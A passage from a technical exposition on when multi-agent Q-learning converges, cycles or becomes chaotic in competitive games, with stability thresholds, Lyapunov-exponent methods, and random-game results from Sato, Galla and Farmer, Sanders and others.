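−T ± √(ab)/3, where ab = −β + (1 − β²)ω² + βω

together with their complex conjugates. All four add up to −4T, as the volume calculation requires. Taking the real part of the square root gives the threshold:

T* = ⅓√((|ab| + Re ab)/2)

where |ab| = √(1 + β² + β⁴) and Re ab = (β² − 3β − 1)/2. The imaginary part of ab is proportional to β² + β − 1. It vanishes at β ≈ 0.618, the value at which the game is zero-sum in disguise, and the threshold is zero there.

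The next table compares the threshold with the rate above which play converges from every starting point.

| β | Stability threshold | Convergence guaranteed above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Shapley's game) | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.116 | 0.173 |
| 0.4 | 0.062 | 0.093 |
| 0.618 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.054 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.170 |

The last column comes from the KL calculation in the previous section, with the best choice of weights for the two players. It gives ½Re√(ab), exactly 1.5 times the stability threshold for every β. The ratio is 1.5 because C multiplies a deviation by 1/3 at uniform play, but by as much as 1/2 when two actions each have probability 1/2. A guarantee that covers every starting point has to allow for the larger multiplier.

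The published conditions are much further from the threshold. At β = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.116, Hussain and colleagues' condition for all games requires T > 1.2, and Leonte and colleagues' condition requires T > 2.

Expanding the dynamics to third order gives a positive c for every β except 0.618, so a stable cycle appears as T falls through the threshold. (This expansion and the thresholds in the table are not in the papers cited here.) For Shapley's game the amplitude equation is

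dA/dt = (1/6 − T)A − (5/112)A³

where A is the amplitude of the oscillation in log-probabilities. At T = 0.16, only 4% below the threshold, this predicts that each action's probability swings between roughly 0.2 and 0.5. The cycle grows so quickly that an operator who lowers T slowly would see steady play give way to large swings within a narrow range of T. With α = 0.01, one turn takes about 360 rounds at onset.

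The direction of the cycle also changes at β ≈ 0.618. Below this value, play moves through the actions in the order 1, 2, 3, as in Shapley's game, and above it the growing deviation rotates the other way. Sparrow and colleagues found the same reversal in fictitious play, where Shapley's cycle shrinks to a point as β rises to 0.618. Above that value, a reversed cycle grows out of the equilibrium, with each player trying to stay one step ahead of the other. The reversed cycle avoids the cells in which the players' actions match, which at β = 1 are the cells where their payoffs sum to zero.

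The reversed cycle attracts fictitious play only when β is above about 0.915. At β = 0.8, for example, Q-learning has a stable cycle when T is just below the threshold of 0.054, but the cycle may not last as T falls further and the learners behave more like fictitious players.

### Rock-paper-scissors and larger networks

The same calculation works for rock-paper-scissors with tie payoffs εx and εy. The two complex numbers are εx + i√3 and εy + i√3, so

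ab = εxεy − 3 + i√3(εx + εy)

With ties of 0.5 and −0.3, the stability threshold is T = 0.032. The sufficient conditions for this game range from T > 0.05 to T > 2, and the highest is more than 60 times the true threshold.

For small tie payoffs, the threshold is close to |εx + εy|/6, so at a given T, the game's distance from zero-sum determines whether the equilibrium is stable. The formula is consistent with the simulations by Sato and Crutchfield. Their limit cycle occurred in a game with a threshold of 0.087, and their chaotic attractor in one with a threshold of 0.022. They used a memory-loss rate of 0.01, which corresponds to T = 0.01, below both thresholds, if the agents' sensitivity to Q-values is 1. They also found that agents could reach a stable equilibrium when the game was nearly zero-sum. At T = 0.01, this requires |εx + εy| to be less than about 0.06.

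In a network where every agent plays this game with its neighbours and every tie has payoff ε, the eigenvalues are −T + λ(ε + i√3)/3 for each eigenvalue λ of the adjacency matrix. If ε is positive, the threshold is ε/3 times the spectral radius. For 101 fully connected agents with ε = 0.1, this is 3.3, so stability requires much more exploration in a dense network.

If ε is negative, the threshold depends instead on the most negative λ, which is −1 in a fully connected network of any size. With ε = −0.1, the threshold is 0.033, and a KL calculation that accounts for the sign guarantees convergence for T > 0.05. The general formula based on the spectral radius requires T > 5 for either sign, because it uses only the size of the departure from zero-sum. In a star, or in a ring with an even number of agents, the eigenvalues come in pairs of opposite sign, so a negative ε is no better than a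 positive one.

### Three players with two actions each

Jordan's 1993 matching pennies game shows that cycles can also begin with only two actions per player. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

Suppose all three play heads. Player 3 is the only loser and switches to tails. Player 2 then loses and switches, and player 1 does the same. Now all three play tails, player 3 is losing again, and the sequence repeats with the sides reversed. As in Shapley's game, the cycle avoids the outcomes where all players get 0, here heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-tails. The total payoff is 2 at every other outcome, compared with an average of 1.5 at the equilibrium, where each player plays heads half the time.

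At this equilibrium the eigenvalues are −T − 1/2 and −T + 1/4 ± 0.43i, so the stability threshold is T = 0.25. A third-order expansion again gives a positive c, which means a stable cycle appears below the threshold.

In this game, play converges from every starting point whenever T is above 0.25, so the local calculation gives the whole answer. To see this, let yₖ be twice the amount by which player k's probability of heads exceeds 1/2. Along the learning equations, the total KL divergence from equilibrium changes at a rate of at most

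½(y₁y₂ + y₂y₃ − y₁y₃) − T(y₁² + y₂² + y₃²)

The first bracket is at most half the second, so the divergence falls whenever T > 1/4. The local and global thresholds coincide here because a player with two actions responds most strongly when it plays them equally often, as it does at the equilibrium.

For N players in such a ring, one of whom wants to mismatch, the threshold is ½cos(π/N). It is zero for two players, where the game is ordinary matching pennies, and rises towards 0.5 as N grows.

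### Unequal learning rates

The calculations so far assume that α/T is the same for all agents. Different learning rates leave the QRE where it is but can change its stability. For two players with rates α₁ and α₂ and the same T, the threshold in the β family satisfies

9T² = ½[R + √(R² + 4I²/k)]

where R and I are the real and imaginary parts of ab, and k = (α₁ + α₂)²/(α₁α₂). Equal rates give k = 4, its smallest value, and recover the formula above. The more the rates differ, the larger k becomes and the lower the threshold falls. In Shapley's game it drops from 0.167 to 0.107 if one player learns ten times as fast as the other, and to 0.040 if it learns a hundred times as fast.

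A cycle occurs only if each player keeps moving while the other is still responding. If one player learns much faster, it nearly finishes responding before the slower one moves, so the slower one faces an almost predictable opponent.

In *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, Leslie and Collins let the players learn at different rates and proved that this version of independent Q-learning converges in some games where the basic version does not. They had already done the same for related algorithms in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, where the two difficult cases were Shapley's game and N-player matching pennies.

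Their theorems guarantee convergence when the ratio between the learning rates grows without limit, but the slowest player then learns very slowly. Fixed ratios give part of the benefit. In Jordan's game, rates in the proportion 1 : 10 : 100 lower the threshold from 0.25 to 0.10. An operator who can set the agents' learning rates can therefore spread them apart instead of raising T, and so avoid moving the equilibrium.

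### Cycles that coexist with a stable equilibrium

Eigenvalues describe only what happens close to the equilibrium. Play that starts further away may still end up in a cycle, even though the equilibrium is stable.

For example, each player in Shapley's game could have a fourth action that earns 1 if the other player also chooses their fourth action, and nothing otherwise. The first three actions earn nothing against the fourth. At T = 0.05 there is a QRE at which both players almost always choose the fourth action, and it is stable because a player who switched alone would earn less. But if the players start out cycling through the first three actions, the fourth earns almost nothing, so its Q-value stays near zero while the highest of the others stays around 0.4 or higher. The softmax rule then picks the fourth action less than once in a thousand rounds, far too rarely for either player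 to learn that it earns 1 when both choose it. Both the equilibrium and the cycle are therefore attracting, and which one the players reach depends on their starting Q-values.

Something similar could happen in the β family between the stability threshold and the guaranteed rate. At β = 0.2, small deviations die out once T is above 0.116, but the KL calculation rules out a large cycle only above 0.173. Simulations in such a gap should start far from the equilibrium, including from some points that put nearly all the probability on one action. It also helps to lower T gradually through the gap and then raise it again, carrying the Q-values over each time. If play starts to cycle at one T on the way down and stops cycling at a higher T on the way up, the equilibrium and the cycle coexist between those two values of T.

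The opposite mistake is also possible, because a run can approach an unstable equilibrium. In fictitious play with β between 0 and 0.618, Sparrow and colleagues found infinitely many exceptional paths that lead to the equilibrium, although most play ends in Shapley's cycle. In Q-learning, a run that starts with exactly equal Q-values and uses expected rewards stays at uniform play, whatever the eigenvalues are. A small random change to the starting values prevents this.

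## Telling chaos from cycles and slow convergence

If strategies are still changing at the end of a long run, the agents may be converging slowly, cycling or behaving chaotically. If they are converging slowly, they only need a longer run. A cycle is predictable, so an opponent that can extrapolate could exploit it, as Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) point out in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*. Chaotic play is much harder to exploit because forecasts of it soon become inaccurate.

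The usual measure of chaos is the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. A system has one exponent for each dimension of its state, and the largest dominates how the gap between two nearby runs changes. If the runs start a tiny distance d apart, the gap changes on average like d × exp(λt). In the learning equations, λ is negative when play converges to a stable fixed point, zero when it settles into a stable cycle, and positive when it is chaotic.

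### Chaos without exploration

The 2002 study examined rock-paper-scissors between two learners that do not explore (T = 0). X gets ε and Y gets −ε from a tie, so the game is zero-sum and the total KL divergence from equilibrium never changes. X always started with probability 0.5 on rock, and the split of the other half between paper and scissors varied across runs. Y always started with probabilities of 0.5 on rock, 0.25 on paper and 0.25 on scissors. The table gives the largest computed Lyapunov exponents, in thousandths per unit of time.

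| Tie payoffs (X, Y) | X's paper: 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25, −0.25 | 49.0 | 35.3 | 16.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 28.1 | 12.1 | 0.2 |

When ties are worth nothing, the motion is regular and the exponents should be zero, so the top row shows the size of the numerical error. Seven of the ten values below it are far too large to be numerical error. At an exponent of 0.0616, the gap between two runs doubles about every 11 time units.

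Starting points that lead to chaotic play lie close to ones that lead to regular play. In 2005, Sato and colleagues compared six starting points in the game with ties of 0.5 and −0.5, all of them 0.744 nats from equilibrium. The exponent was 0.036 when X began by playing rock with probability 0.05, 0.042 at 0.06 and 0.026 at 0.08, but it was nearly zero at 0.07, 0.09 and 0.10. Distance from equilibrium alone therefore doesn't determine whether play will be chaotic.

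This is conservative chaos, which physicists call Hamiltonian chaos. It has no attractor, so the starting point continues to affect play indefinitely. The chaos cannot last if all the agents explore, even slightly, because play in a zero-sum game then converges.

The same two papers also tested non-zero-sum games without exploration. With tie payoffs of −0.1 and 0.05, play moved closer and closer to the corners of the strategy space, where each agent uses one action almost exclusively. Each agent went from rock to scissors to paper and back to rock, and the two took turns winning. Each stay near a corner lasted longer than the one before, roughly in proportion to the time already elapsed, so no two laps took the same time even though the order of the corners stayed the same. Such a path is called a heteroclinic cycle.

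With tie rewards of 0.1 and −0.05, the visits still lengthened on average, but irregularly. Sato and colleagues trace this to the reward for ties, which gives a losing agent an alternative to switching to the winning action. They describe the result as a chaotic transient that lasts forever. Neither pattern can continue indefinitely when T is positive, because exploration limits how close play can get to the corners.

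### Chaos with exploration

When agents explore, volume in the space of log-odds shrinks, so lasting chaos must occur on a set with zero volume, called a strange attractor. Starting points that lead to the same attractor generally give the same Lyapunov exponents, which makes this dissipative chaos easier to study than conservative chaos.

Sato and colleagues followed the onset of such chaos in the game with tie payoffs of 0.5 and −0.3 by fixing Y's exploration rate at 0.01 and lowering X's. The equilibrium was stable while X's rate stayed above 0.055. (One sentence in the paper is reversed, but the paper's eigenvalue formula confirms the direction given here.) At that point the two rates average 0.0325, in line with the stability threshold for equal rates.

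In this game, play followed a limit cycle when agent X's exploration rate was 0.025 or 0.021. Lowering the rate from 0.021 to 0.0198, a reduction of about 6%, made play chaotic. The change happened through period doubling, in which a cycle begins to repeat only after two laps, then after four, and so on until it never repeats.

When both rates were 0.01, play was chaotic but took about 10⁸ time units to reach its long-run behaviour. Few training runs would last long enough to show it.

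Whether chaos appears also depends on the sign of the departure from zero-sum. At T = 0.01, Sato and Crutchfield found a positive exponent over a significant part of the range of tie payoffs they tested. The 2005 paper adds that chaos occurs only if the two tie payoffs add up to more than zero. This finding comes from simulations, but it makes a cycle a reasonable first guess when the sum is negative.

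The 2005 paper also simulated three agents, with a payoff of 2 for beating both opponents and ties worth 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. At T = 0.01, two Lyapunov exponents were positive, 0.045 and 0.006, so nearby trajectories could separate in two independent directions. The six exponents sum to −0.060, the rate at which volume shrinks for three agents with three actions each at this T. This match is a check on the calculation.

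### Erratic play in the β family

In the three-action family, fictitious play leads to Shapley's cycle when β is below 0.618 and to the reversed cycle when β is above about 0.915. Between these values, it typically settles into neither. At β = 0.75, for example, Sparrow and colleagues found that the players switch actions in no lasting order.

The sequel, *Fictitious Play in 3 × 3 Games* (van Strien and Sparrow, 2009), explains the mechanism. Along one path, both players are always indifferent between two of their actions. Near it, each player alternates between the same two actions, sometimes for a very long time, before a decisive move to the third. The paper calls this dithering. The path neither attracts nor repels nearby play, which wanders towards it and away again rather like a random walk.

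Their chaos theorem concerns the number of moves between a decisive move and the second decisive move after it. For any sequence of the labels "short", "medium" and "long", which stand for three neighbouring ranges of this number, some starting point produces play that follows the sequence exactly. Since every sequence is possible, past play does not determine what comes next in any simple way, and tiny differences in the start eventually matter. For β below 0.618 these paths are among the exceptional ones that lead to the equilibrium, while above 0.618 they never reach it. The results still hold after small changes to the payoffs, so they don't depend on the symmetry of the game.

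The theorem does not establish how common such starting points are. They could be so rare that a random start would never be one of them, and when β is above 0.915 they coexist with a cycle that attracts other play. Van Strien and Sparrow also report that almost all starts lead to chaos for some range of β between 0.618 and 0.915, but their evidence is numerical.

At very low T, Q-learners behave much like fictitious players, so β between 0.618 and 0.915 is a sensible place to look for chaos. The theorems do not prove that chaos occurs there for Q-learners, because they allow small changes in the payoffs but not a softmax response in place of a best response. A softmax player that is nearly indifferent between two actions mixes them instead of alternating, which may remove much of the dithering.

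At β = 0.75, the formulas for this family give a stability threshold of T = 0.039 and guarantee convergence from every starting point when T is above 0.058. Any chaos in the Q-learning dynamics at this β must therefore occur below T = 0.058.

At β ≈ 0.618, where the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, fictitious play converges, but Sparrow and colleagues note that it does so chaotically. Q-learners with positive T instead spiral in regularly once they are close to the equilibrium, because softmax is smooth and the equations there are almost linear.

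### Chaos caused by large updates

All the examples so far involve continuous-time equations. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* proves that chaos can occur in a setting where those equations would always converge. In each round, every agent in a very large population chooses between two options, such as two roads, and each option gets worse as more agents use it. The agents learn by multiplicative weights with fixed learning rates, and different types of agent may have different rates and initial strategies.

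Let m be the share of the population that uses the first option and b the share at which both options cost the same. If an agent of type i picks the first option with probability xᵢ, then after each round

new ln(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)) = old ln(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)) − aᵢ(m − b)

The step size aᵢ rises with the agent's learning rate. Costs are proportional to population size, so aᵢ is too. Unlike Q-learning with positive T, this rule does not reduce the weight of old costs over time.

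From any given starting point, play converges to an equilibrium if all the step sizes are small enough. If they are all large enough and b is not 1/2, the paper proves Li-Yorke chaos, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting points, any two of which lead to paths that come arbitrarily close and then move apart infinitely often. As with fictitious play, this proves that chaotic starting points exist, but not that they are typical.

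The chaos comes from the size of the update. Close to equilibrium, one round multiplies the gap m − b by 1 − S, where S is the population average of aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ). If S is below 1, the gap shrinks steadily. If S is above 2, each update overshoots the equilibrium and leaves a larger gap than before. The paper's main example has two equally large groups, with b = 0.3 and the second group learning three times as fast as the first. For the starting point used there, S reaches 2 when the first group's step size is about 4.6. The paper's simulations increase that step size up to 14 and show the equilibrium becoming unstable and chaos appearing.

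The game matters less, though the proof does require the two options to have different cost functions. It isn't a competitive game in the sense used here, because all the agents benefit from spreading out. The result is therefore a warning about step sizes and provides little evidence about whether competition produces chaos. Adding users increases every aᵢ, so growth in demand can destabilise an unchanged algorithm.

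Averages would not reveal that play has failed to converge. The paper proves that the time average of m converges to b even when play is chaotic, and in one chaotic simulation the average costs levelled off within 75 rounds. Chaotic play also sometimes led to lower costs than a regular cycle in the simulations.

Smaller updates would remove this chaos. They would not remove the chaos in rock-paper-scissors without exploration, which is already present in the continuous-time equations.

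### How a converging run can fail the test

Many experiments sort runs with simple numerical rules. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, by Hussain and Belardinelli, ran Q-learning for 75,000 steps in randomly drawn games and examined the last 10,000. A run counted as convergent if it passed two tests:

- For every action of every agent, the highest probability minus the lowest, divided by the highest, was below 0.01.
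- The variance of the probabilities over time, averaged over all agents and actions, was below 10⁻⁵.

The paper acknowledges that slow convergence can fail these tests. To see when this happens, let m now stand for the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the matrix M from the stability calculation. Near a stable QRE, and with small learning steps, deviations shrink in each round at a rate of about

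α(1 − m/T)

This is slow if α is small or if T is only just above the stability threshold.

In Shapley's game at T = 0.175, which is 5% above its threshold, and with α = 0.001, swings in the probabilities shrink slowly. If they start at about 40% either side of the equilibrium value of 1/3, they are still about 1.4% after 65,000 rounds, when the test window opens. The relative range is then between 2% and 3%, so the run fails the first test but passes the second. A run twice as long passes both, because its range over the last 10,000 rounds is only about 0.1%.

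Runs that failed could still count as periodic if, for some interval τ, the strategies at times 0, τ, 2τ and 3τ of the window all lay within 0.01 of one another. Taken literally, this rule accepts τ = 1, so any strategy that changes by less than about 0.003 per round counts as periodic. The rule also misses slow cycles, because three full cycles have to fit into 10,000 rounds. Just below the threshold in Shapley's game, with α = 0.001, one cycle takes about 3,600 rounds, so three do not fit.

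The paper labels the remaining runs non-convergent, but notes that this does not mean they are chaotic. They could include long cycles, slow convergence and quasi-periodic motion, which combines two or more cycles whose periods have no common multiple, so the motion never exactly repeats.

The same caution applies to trajectories that look chaotic. The paper reports chaotic behaviour at T = 0.1 for seven agents in a ring, each pair playing rock-paper-scissors with tie payoffs of 0.1 and −0.05. Yet the KL calculation for network games guarantees that the Q-learning dynamics converge in this ring whenever T is above 0.025, so the irregular motion must come from something other than these dynamics, most likely the size of the learning steps.

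### A procedure for classifying a run

The following steps separate the possibilities more reliably than a plot does.

1. **Take out the noise.** Calculate rewards from the opponents' strategies instead of sampling their actions. Random draws push two runs apart even when the learning itself is not chaotic.
2. **Discard the transient.** Q-values remember about 1/α rounds, so discard many times that number before measuring anything.
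3. **Test for a fixed point.** Apply the range and variance tests. If the run fails, solve the softmax equations starting from the latest strategies. If this finds a QRE nearby with stable eigenvalues, check whether the distance to it is still shrinking.
4. **Test for a repeating orbit.** Choose one action of one agent, and record everyone's strategies each time its probability rises through its average value. Compare these snapshots with one another.
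5. **Estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent.** Copy the run and change one Q-value by a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁸. Advance both runs for a short time, note the logarithm of the factor by which the gap has grown, and shrink the gap back to its original size without changing its direction. Repeat this many times. The exponent is the sum of the logarithms divided by the total time.
6. **Repeat everything** with longer runs, other starting points and a smaller α.

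| Behaviour | Snapshots in step 4 | Largest exponent | Effect of a longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow convergence | Close in on one point | Negative | Movement keeps shrinking |
| Limit cycle | One point, or a few visited in a fixed order | Zero | Nothing changes |
| Quasi-periodic motion | A closed curve, with two rhythms | Zero | The curve fills in |
| Chaos | Scattered | Positive | The exponent settles above zero |

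The gap in step 5 has to stay tiny because two ordinary runs can end far apart without chaos, by reaching different equilibria or different points on the same cycle. Multiplying an exponent by α/T gives its value per round, since one unit of time in the equations lasts T/α rounds.

A cycle caused by overshooting can repeat after a whole number of rounds, often just two. A stable cycle of this kind has a negative exponent, so it must be identified in step 4. Reducing α in step 6 should also make it disappear, whereas a cycle that comes from the equations themselves keeps its shape and takes more rounds to complete.

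An estimated exponent is never exactly zero. In regular motion without exploration, the gap between nearby trajectories typically grows in proportion to time, which gives an estimate of about (ln t)/t. After 10,000 time units this is 0.0009, similar to the errors in the top row of the 2002 results. The estimate keeps falling as the run gets longer, whereas it levels off above zero if the true exponent is positive.

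Even a clearly positive estimate of the Lyapunov exponent may describe only a transient. Suppose two agents play zero-sum rock-paper-scissors with tie payoffs of 0.5 and −0.5 at T = 0.001, starting from a point where the exponent without exploration is about 0.06. Over the first 300 time units, a tiny gap between two runs could grow by a factor of tens of millions, while the theorem for zero-sum games guarantees only a 26% fall in the divergence from equilibrium over that time. The run would look chaotic by every test above even though it is certain to converge.

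## Predicting behaviour when only the degree of competition is known

Every check so far requires the payoff tables, but a designer may have to choose an exploration rate before those exist, knowing only roughly how far one agent's gain is another's loss. The statistical approach is to consider many random games with the same degree of competition and find what fraction of them settle at a given T. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) traces the idea to Robert May, who in 1972 studied the stability of large systems through the statistics of their interactions because nobody could measure every interaction separately.

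### Drawing games at random

In the standard version, every payoff comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The payoffs of two opponents in the same outcome have correlation Γ, and all other pairs of payoffs are independent. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, at Γ = 0 the two players' payoffs are independent, and at Γ = 1 they are identical. If a and c are independent draws from this normal distribution, giving the first player a and the second Γa + √(1 − Γ²)c produces the required correlation. The normal distribution is the usual choice because it has the highest entropy for a given mean, variance and correlation, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those three.

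One can also calculate Γ for an existing two-player game by subtracting the row and column averages from each payoff table, adding back the overall average, and correlating the two tables cell by cell. Γ is −1 exactly when the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. In the three-action family, Γ is −0.5 for Shapley's game (β = 0), −0.76 at β = 0.2 and −1 at β ≈ 0.618.

### How averaging over games gives a boundary

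With many actions, the individual payoffs average out and only a few statistics matter. The case Γ = 0 can be worked out by hand. Let players X and Y have n actions each.

1. The reward for each of X's actions is a sum of n random payoffs, weighted by Y's probabilities yⱼ. Across X's actions, these rewards follow a normal distribution with variance Σyⱼ².
2. Write q = nΣyⱼ² for the concentration of Y's strategy. It is 1 if Y plays uniformly and n if Y always plays the same action. The variance of X's rewards is then q/n.
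3. X plays the softmax of its rewards. The exponential of a normal variable has a known mean and variance, and these give X's strategy a concentration of exp(q/(nT²)).
4. The two players are statistically alike, so at equilibrium they have the same concentration:

q = exp(q/(nT²))

Taking logarithms gives (ln q)/q = 1/(nT²). The left side is never more than 1/e, a value it reaches at q = e, so the equation has a solution only if

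T ≥ √(e/n)

For 50 actions, this boundary is T = 0.23. At T = 0.3 the solution is q = 1.35, and each player spreads its play about as widely as if it used 37 actions equally. At the boundary this number is 18. Below the boundary, concentration reinforces itself, because the more one player concentrates, the more the other's rewards differ, and the more the other concentrates in turn. Every finite game still has a QRE there, but it puts so much probability on a few actions that the averaging in step 1 no longer works.

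*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) uses a longer calculation, taken from the physics of disordered materials, that also covers negative Γ. The calculation follows one representative action, whose reward consists of random noise and a feedback term proportional to Γ. If X plays an action more often, Y adapts, and when Γ is negative this tends to lower the reward for that action, which damps the fluctuations. The last step is to check whether small disturbances die out.

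The boundary must be found numerically when Γ lies between −1 and 0. It falls as Γ approaches −1 and reaches T = 0 for two-player zero-sum games, in agreement with the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues. Sanders and colleagues showed that at Γ = 0 the equilibrium loses stability at the same T at which the equation for q no longer has solutions.

### Two players with fifty actions

Galla and Farmer studied experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that economists have fitted to the behaviour of people in experiments. In their version, each player updates all its values by

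Qᵢ ← (1 − α)Qᵢ + rᵢ

and plays action i with a probability proportional to exp(βQᵢ). The Q-learning update has an extra factor α in front of the reward, so its values are α times as large. The strategies are therefore identical to those of Q-learning with T = α/β. The paper also rescales payoffs and strategies, which makes its α/β equal to T√n in the units used here and puts the boundary for Γ = 0 at √e ≈ 1.65.

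The simulations used 50 actions per player, β = 0.01 and values of Γ from −1 to 0. Play usually reached a fixed point when Γ was near −1 and α was large. When Γ was near 0 and α was small, play followed limit cycles or chaotic attractors. In the most irregular example, an action's probability could be high in occasional bursts and then fall as low as 10⁻⁷². Some runs looked irregular for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point.

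To check the boundary in larger games, Galla and Farmer drew ten games for each Γ and lowered α/β until more than half of them failed to settle within 15,000 steps. The results agreed closely with the theory.

They also measured the dimension of the attractors, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which play moves. To calculate it, they ordered the Lyapunov exponents from largest to smallest, counted how many they could add before the total turned negative, and then added a fraction, the last non-negative total divided by the size of the next exponent. For example, exponents of 0.05, 0 and −0.1 give a dimension of 2 + 0.05/0.1 = 2.5. With 50 actions each, the dimension could be at most 98.

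The highest dimensions occurred at Γ ≈ −0.6, where payoffs were moderately opposed, with very little exploration. Galla and Farmer say they do not understand why. They discarded runs in which the dimension estimate had not stabilised after a million steps. Few runs stabilised when the dimension was very high, so the averages there come from a small selection of the games. Among irregular games, the dimension tended to grow with the number of actions, but the simulations could not show whether it levels off.

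An opponent can forecast play more easily on a low-dimensional attractor, because a similar situation soon recurs and what followed it last time is likely to happen again. A close match takes impractically long to appear when the attractor is high-dimensional. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that some games cannot be learned by any algorithm that works from past data, but they tested only one family of learning rules.

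### More players in one joint game

Sanders and colleagues extended the method to a single game with p players, where each payoff depends jointly on everyone's actions. Their Γ still equals −1 when payoffs sum to zero, although the correlation between any two players' payoffs is then only −1/(p − 1).

In a joint game, the variance of an agent's rewards is the product of its opponents' concentrations, (q/n)^(p−1). The steps above then give a boundary for Γ = 0 at

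T = √(e(p − 1)/n^(p−1))

Sanders and colleagues measure T in units of 1/√(n^(p−1)), the standard deviation of an agent's rewards across its actions when everyone else plays uniformly. The boundary is then √(e(p − 1)), which grows without limit as the number of players p increases and hardly depends on Γ when p is large. They conclude that the region where learning is guaranteed to settle vanishes, and that complex behaviour is the norm in complicated games with many players.

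The T at the boundary depends heavily on the units used for payoffs. If payoffs keep a standard deviation of 1 as players are added, then with ten actions each, it falls from 0.52 for two players to 0.23 for three and 0.03 for five. Averaging over so many combinations of opponents' actions leaves an agent's own actions with almost equal payoffs, so even modest exploration keeps play near uniform. The result of Sanders and colleagues is about agents that explore little enough to respond to the tiny differences in payoff that remain.

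Their simulations covered two, three, four and five players with 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively. Memory limited these sizes, since a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. They ran each setting from 500 random starting points for up to 500,000 steps. In their units, the unstable region grew with the number of players. With more than two players, it included zero-sum games over a range of positive T. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which requires the payoffs to split into two-player games.

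Below the boundary, Sanders and colleagues found that games with negative Γ have limit cycles in a narrow band just under it and chaos at lower T. In one game with three players, 20 actions each and Γ = −0.5, play showed a limit cycle at T = 0.038, low-dimensional chaos at T = 0.037 and high-dimensional chaos at T = 0.01. For positive Γ, where the agents' interests partly coincide, lasting chaos is rare. Weakly correlated payoffs often lead to limit cycles, and strongly correlated ones to many stable fixed points. The starting point determines which fixed point play reaches.

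### Networks and the number of neighbours

*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* applies the same method to network games in which every agent has N₀ neighbours. The total number of agents does not appear in its stability condition.

The hand calculation shows why. Rewards from N₀ neighbours are independent sums, so their variance is N₀q/n, and the boundary for Γ = 0 becomes

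T = √(eN₀/n)

Distant agents affect the result only through the concentration of the neighbours' strategies, which is the same everywhere. For other values of Γ, the boundary is likewise √N₀ times its two-player value, because the noise and the feedback scale together. (The paper solves its condition numerically and does not give these formulas.)

The table applies the formulas to agents with ten actions each, Γ = 0 and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1.

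| Agents | Ring | Fully connected network | One joint game | Joint game, in the units of Sanders and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.56 | 0.0002 | 4.9 |

*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* treats the fully connected network as the case Sanders and colleagues studied, but the two are different games. They share a formula at Γ = 0 when each is written in its own units. At Γ = −1, Q-learning converges in the network at every positive T, but it may not converge in the joint game that Sanders and colleagues studied.

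Q-learning typically converges at a much lower T than worst-case guarantees require. In a ring with 50 actions and Γ = 0, the boundary is T = 0.33, while the sharpest earlier guarantee for network games requires T above about 10. That guarantee must hold even when players concentrate on one or two actions, which is rare when T is above the boundary.

To test the theory, Hussain and Belardinelli drew 50 games with 50 actions per agent for each combination of Γ and T, and ran Q-learning for 75,000 steps. As they added agents, the convergence boundary stayed the same in rings but moved to higher T in fully connected networks. They found the same contrast in a further 250 games with random Γ, where one value of T was enough for rings of every size to converge, but no single value was enough for all fully connected networks.

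The observed boundary lay at a higher T than the predicted one. The paper attributes the gap to slow convergence, which its test can misclassify as non-convergence. Large learning steps would similarly raise the observed boundary, especially near Γ = −1, where the equations require almost no exploration for convergence.

The paper's rock-paper-scissors illustration doesn't confirm the boundary derived from random games. With 50 agents in a ring, play settled at T ≈ 0.3, while a fully connected network needed a much larger T. With seven agents, a ring settled at T = 0.35, but a fully connected network needed T = 1. The learning equations converge at much lower T, above 0.075 even in the fully connected network of seven. Step size is therefore the likelier explanation, as it is for the irregular play at T = 0.1 in the ring of seven. If α was about 0.1, the linearised update would need T above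 roughly 0.27 to converge in the ring and 0.79 in the fully connected network of seven. Someone running the algorithm with such steps would still see the difference between the networks.

### Best-reply cycles as a predictor

Γ ignores which action beats which. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, use this information to predict whether learning converges. If the players start from any action and take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current action, they end up either at a pure Nash equilibrium or in a cycle, like the six-cell cycle in Shapley's game. The larger the share of cycles, the less likely learning is to converge.

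For unrelated random payoffs, one can calculate how often such a sequence ends in a cycle. Each new best reply is equally likely to be any of the n actions. The sequence stops when it reaches an action it has already visited, and it has found a pure equilibrium only if that is the player's most recent one. (These figures come from that calculation, not from the 2019 paper.)

| Actions per player | Sequences that end in a cycle |
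|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 50 | 77% |

Competition makes cycles more common. In a random zero-sum game where each player has ten actions, the chance that a pure equilibrium exists is about 1 in 9,200, so best replies almost always cycle.

Yet Q-learning with any positive T converges in all of those zero-sum games. Best replies depend only on which payoff is largest, so they do not reflect how strong exploration is relative to the size of the payoffs. In the three-action family, for example, best replies form the same cycle for every β strictly between −1 and 1, but the stability threshold varies with β and is zero at β ≈ 0.618. Best-reply cycles are therefore most useful as a warning about agents that explore very little in games that fail the zero-sum test. Finding them is easy because it requires only a ranking of each player's payoffs.

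### Whether random games resemble real ones

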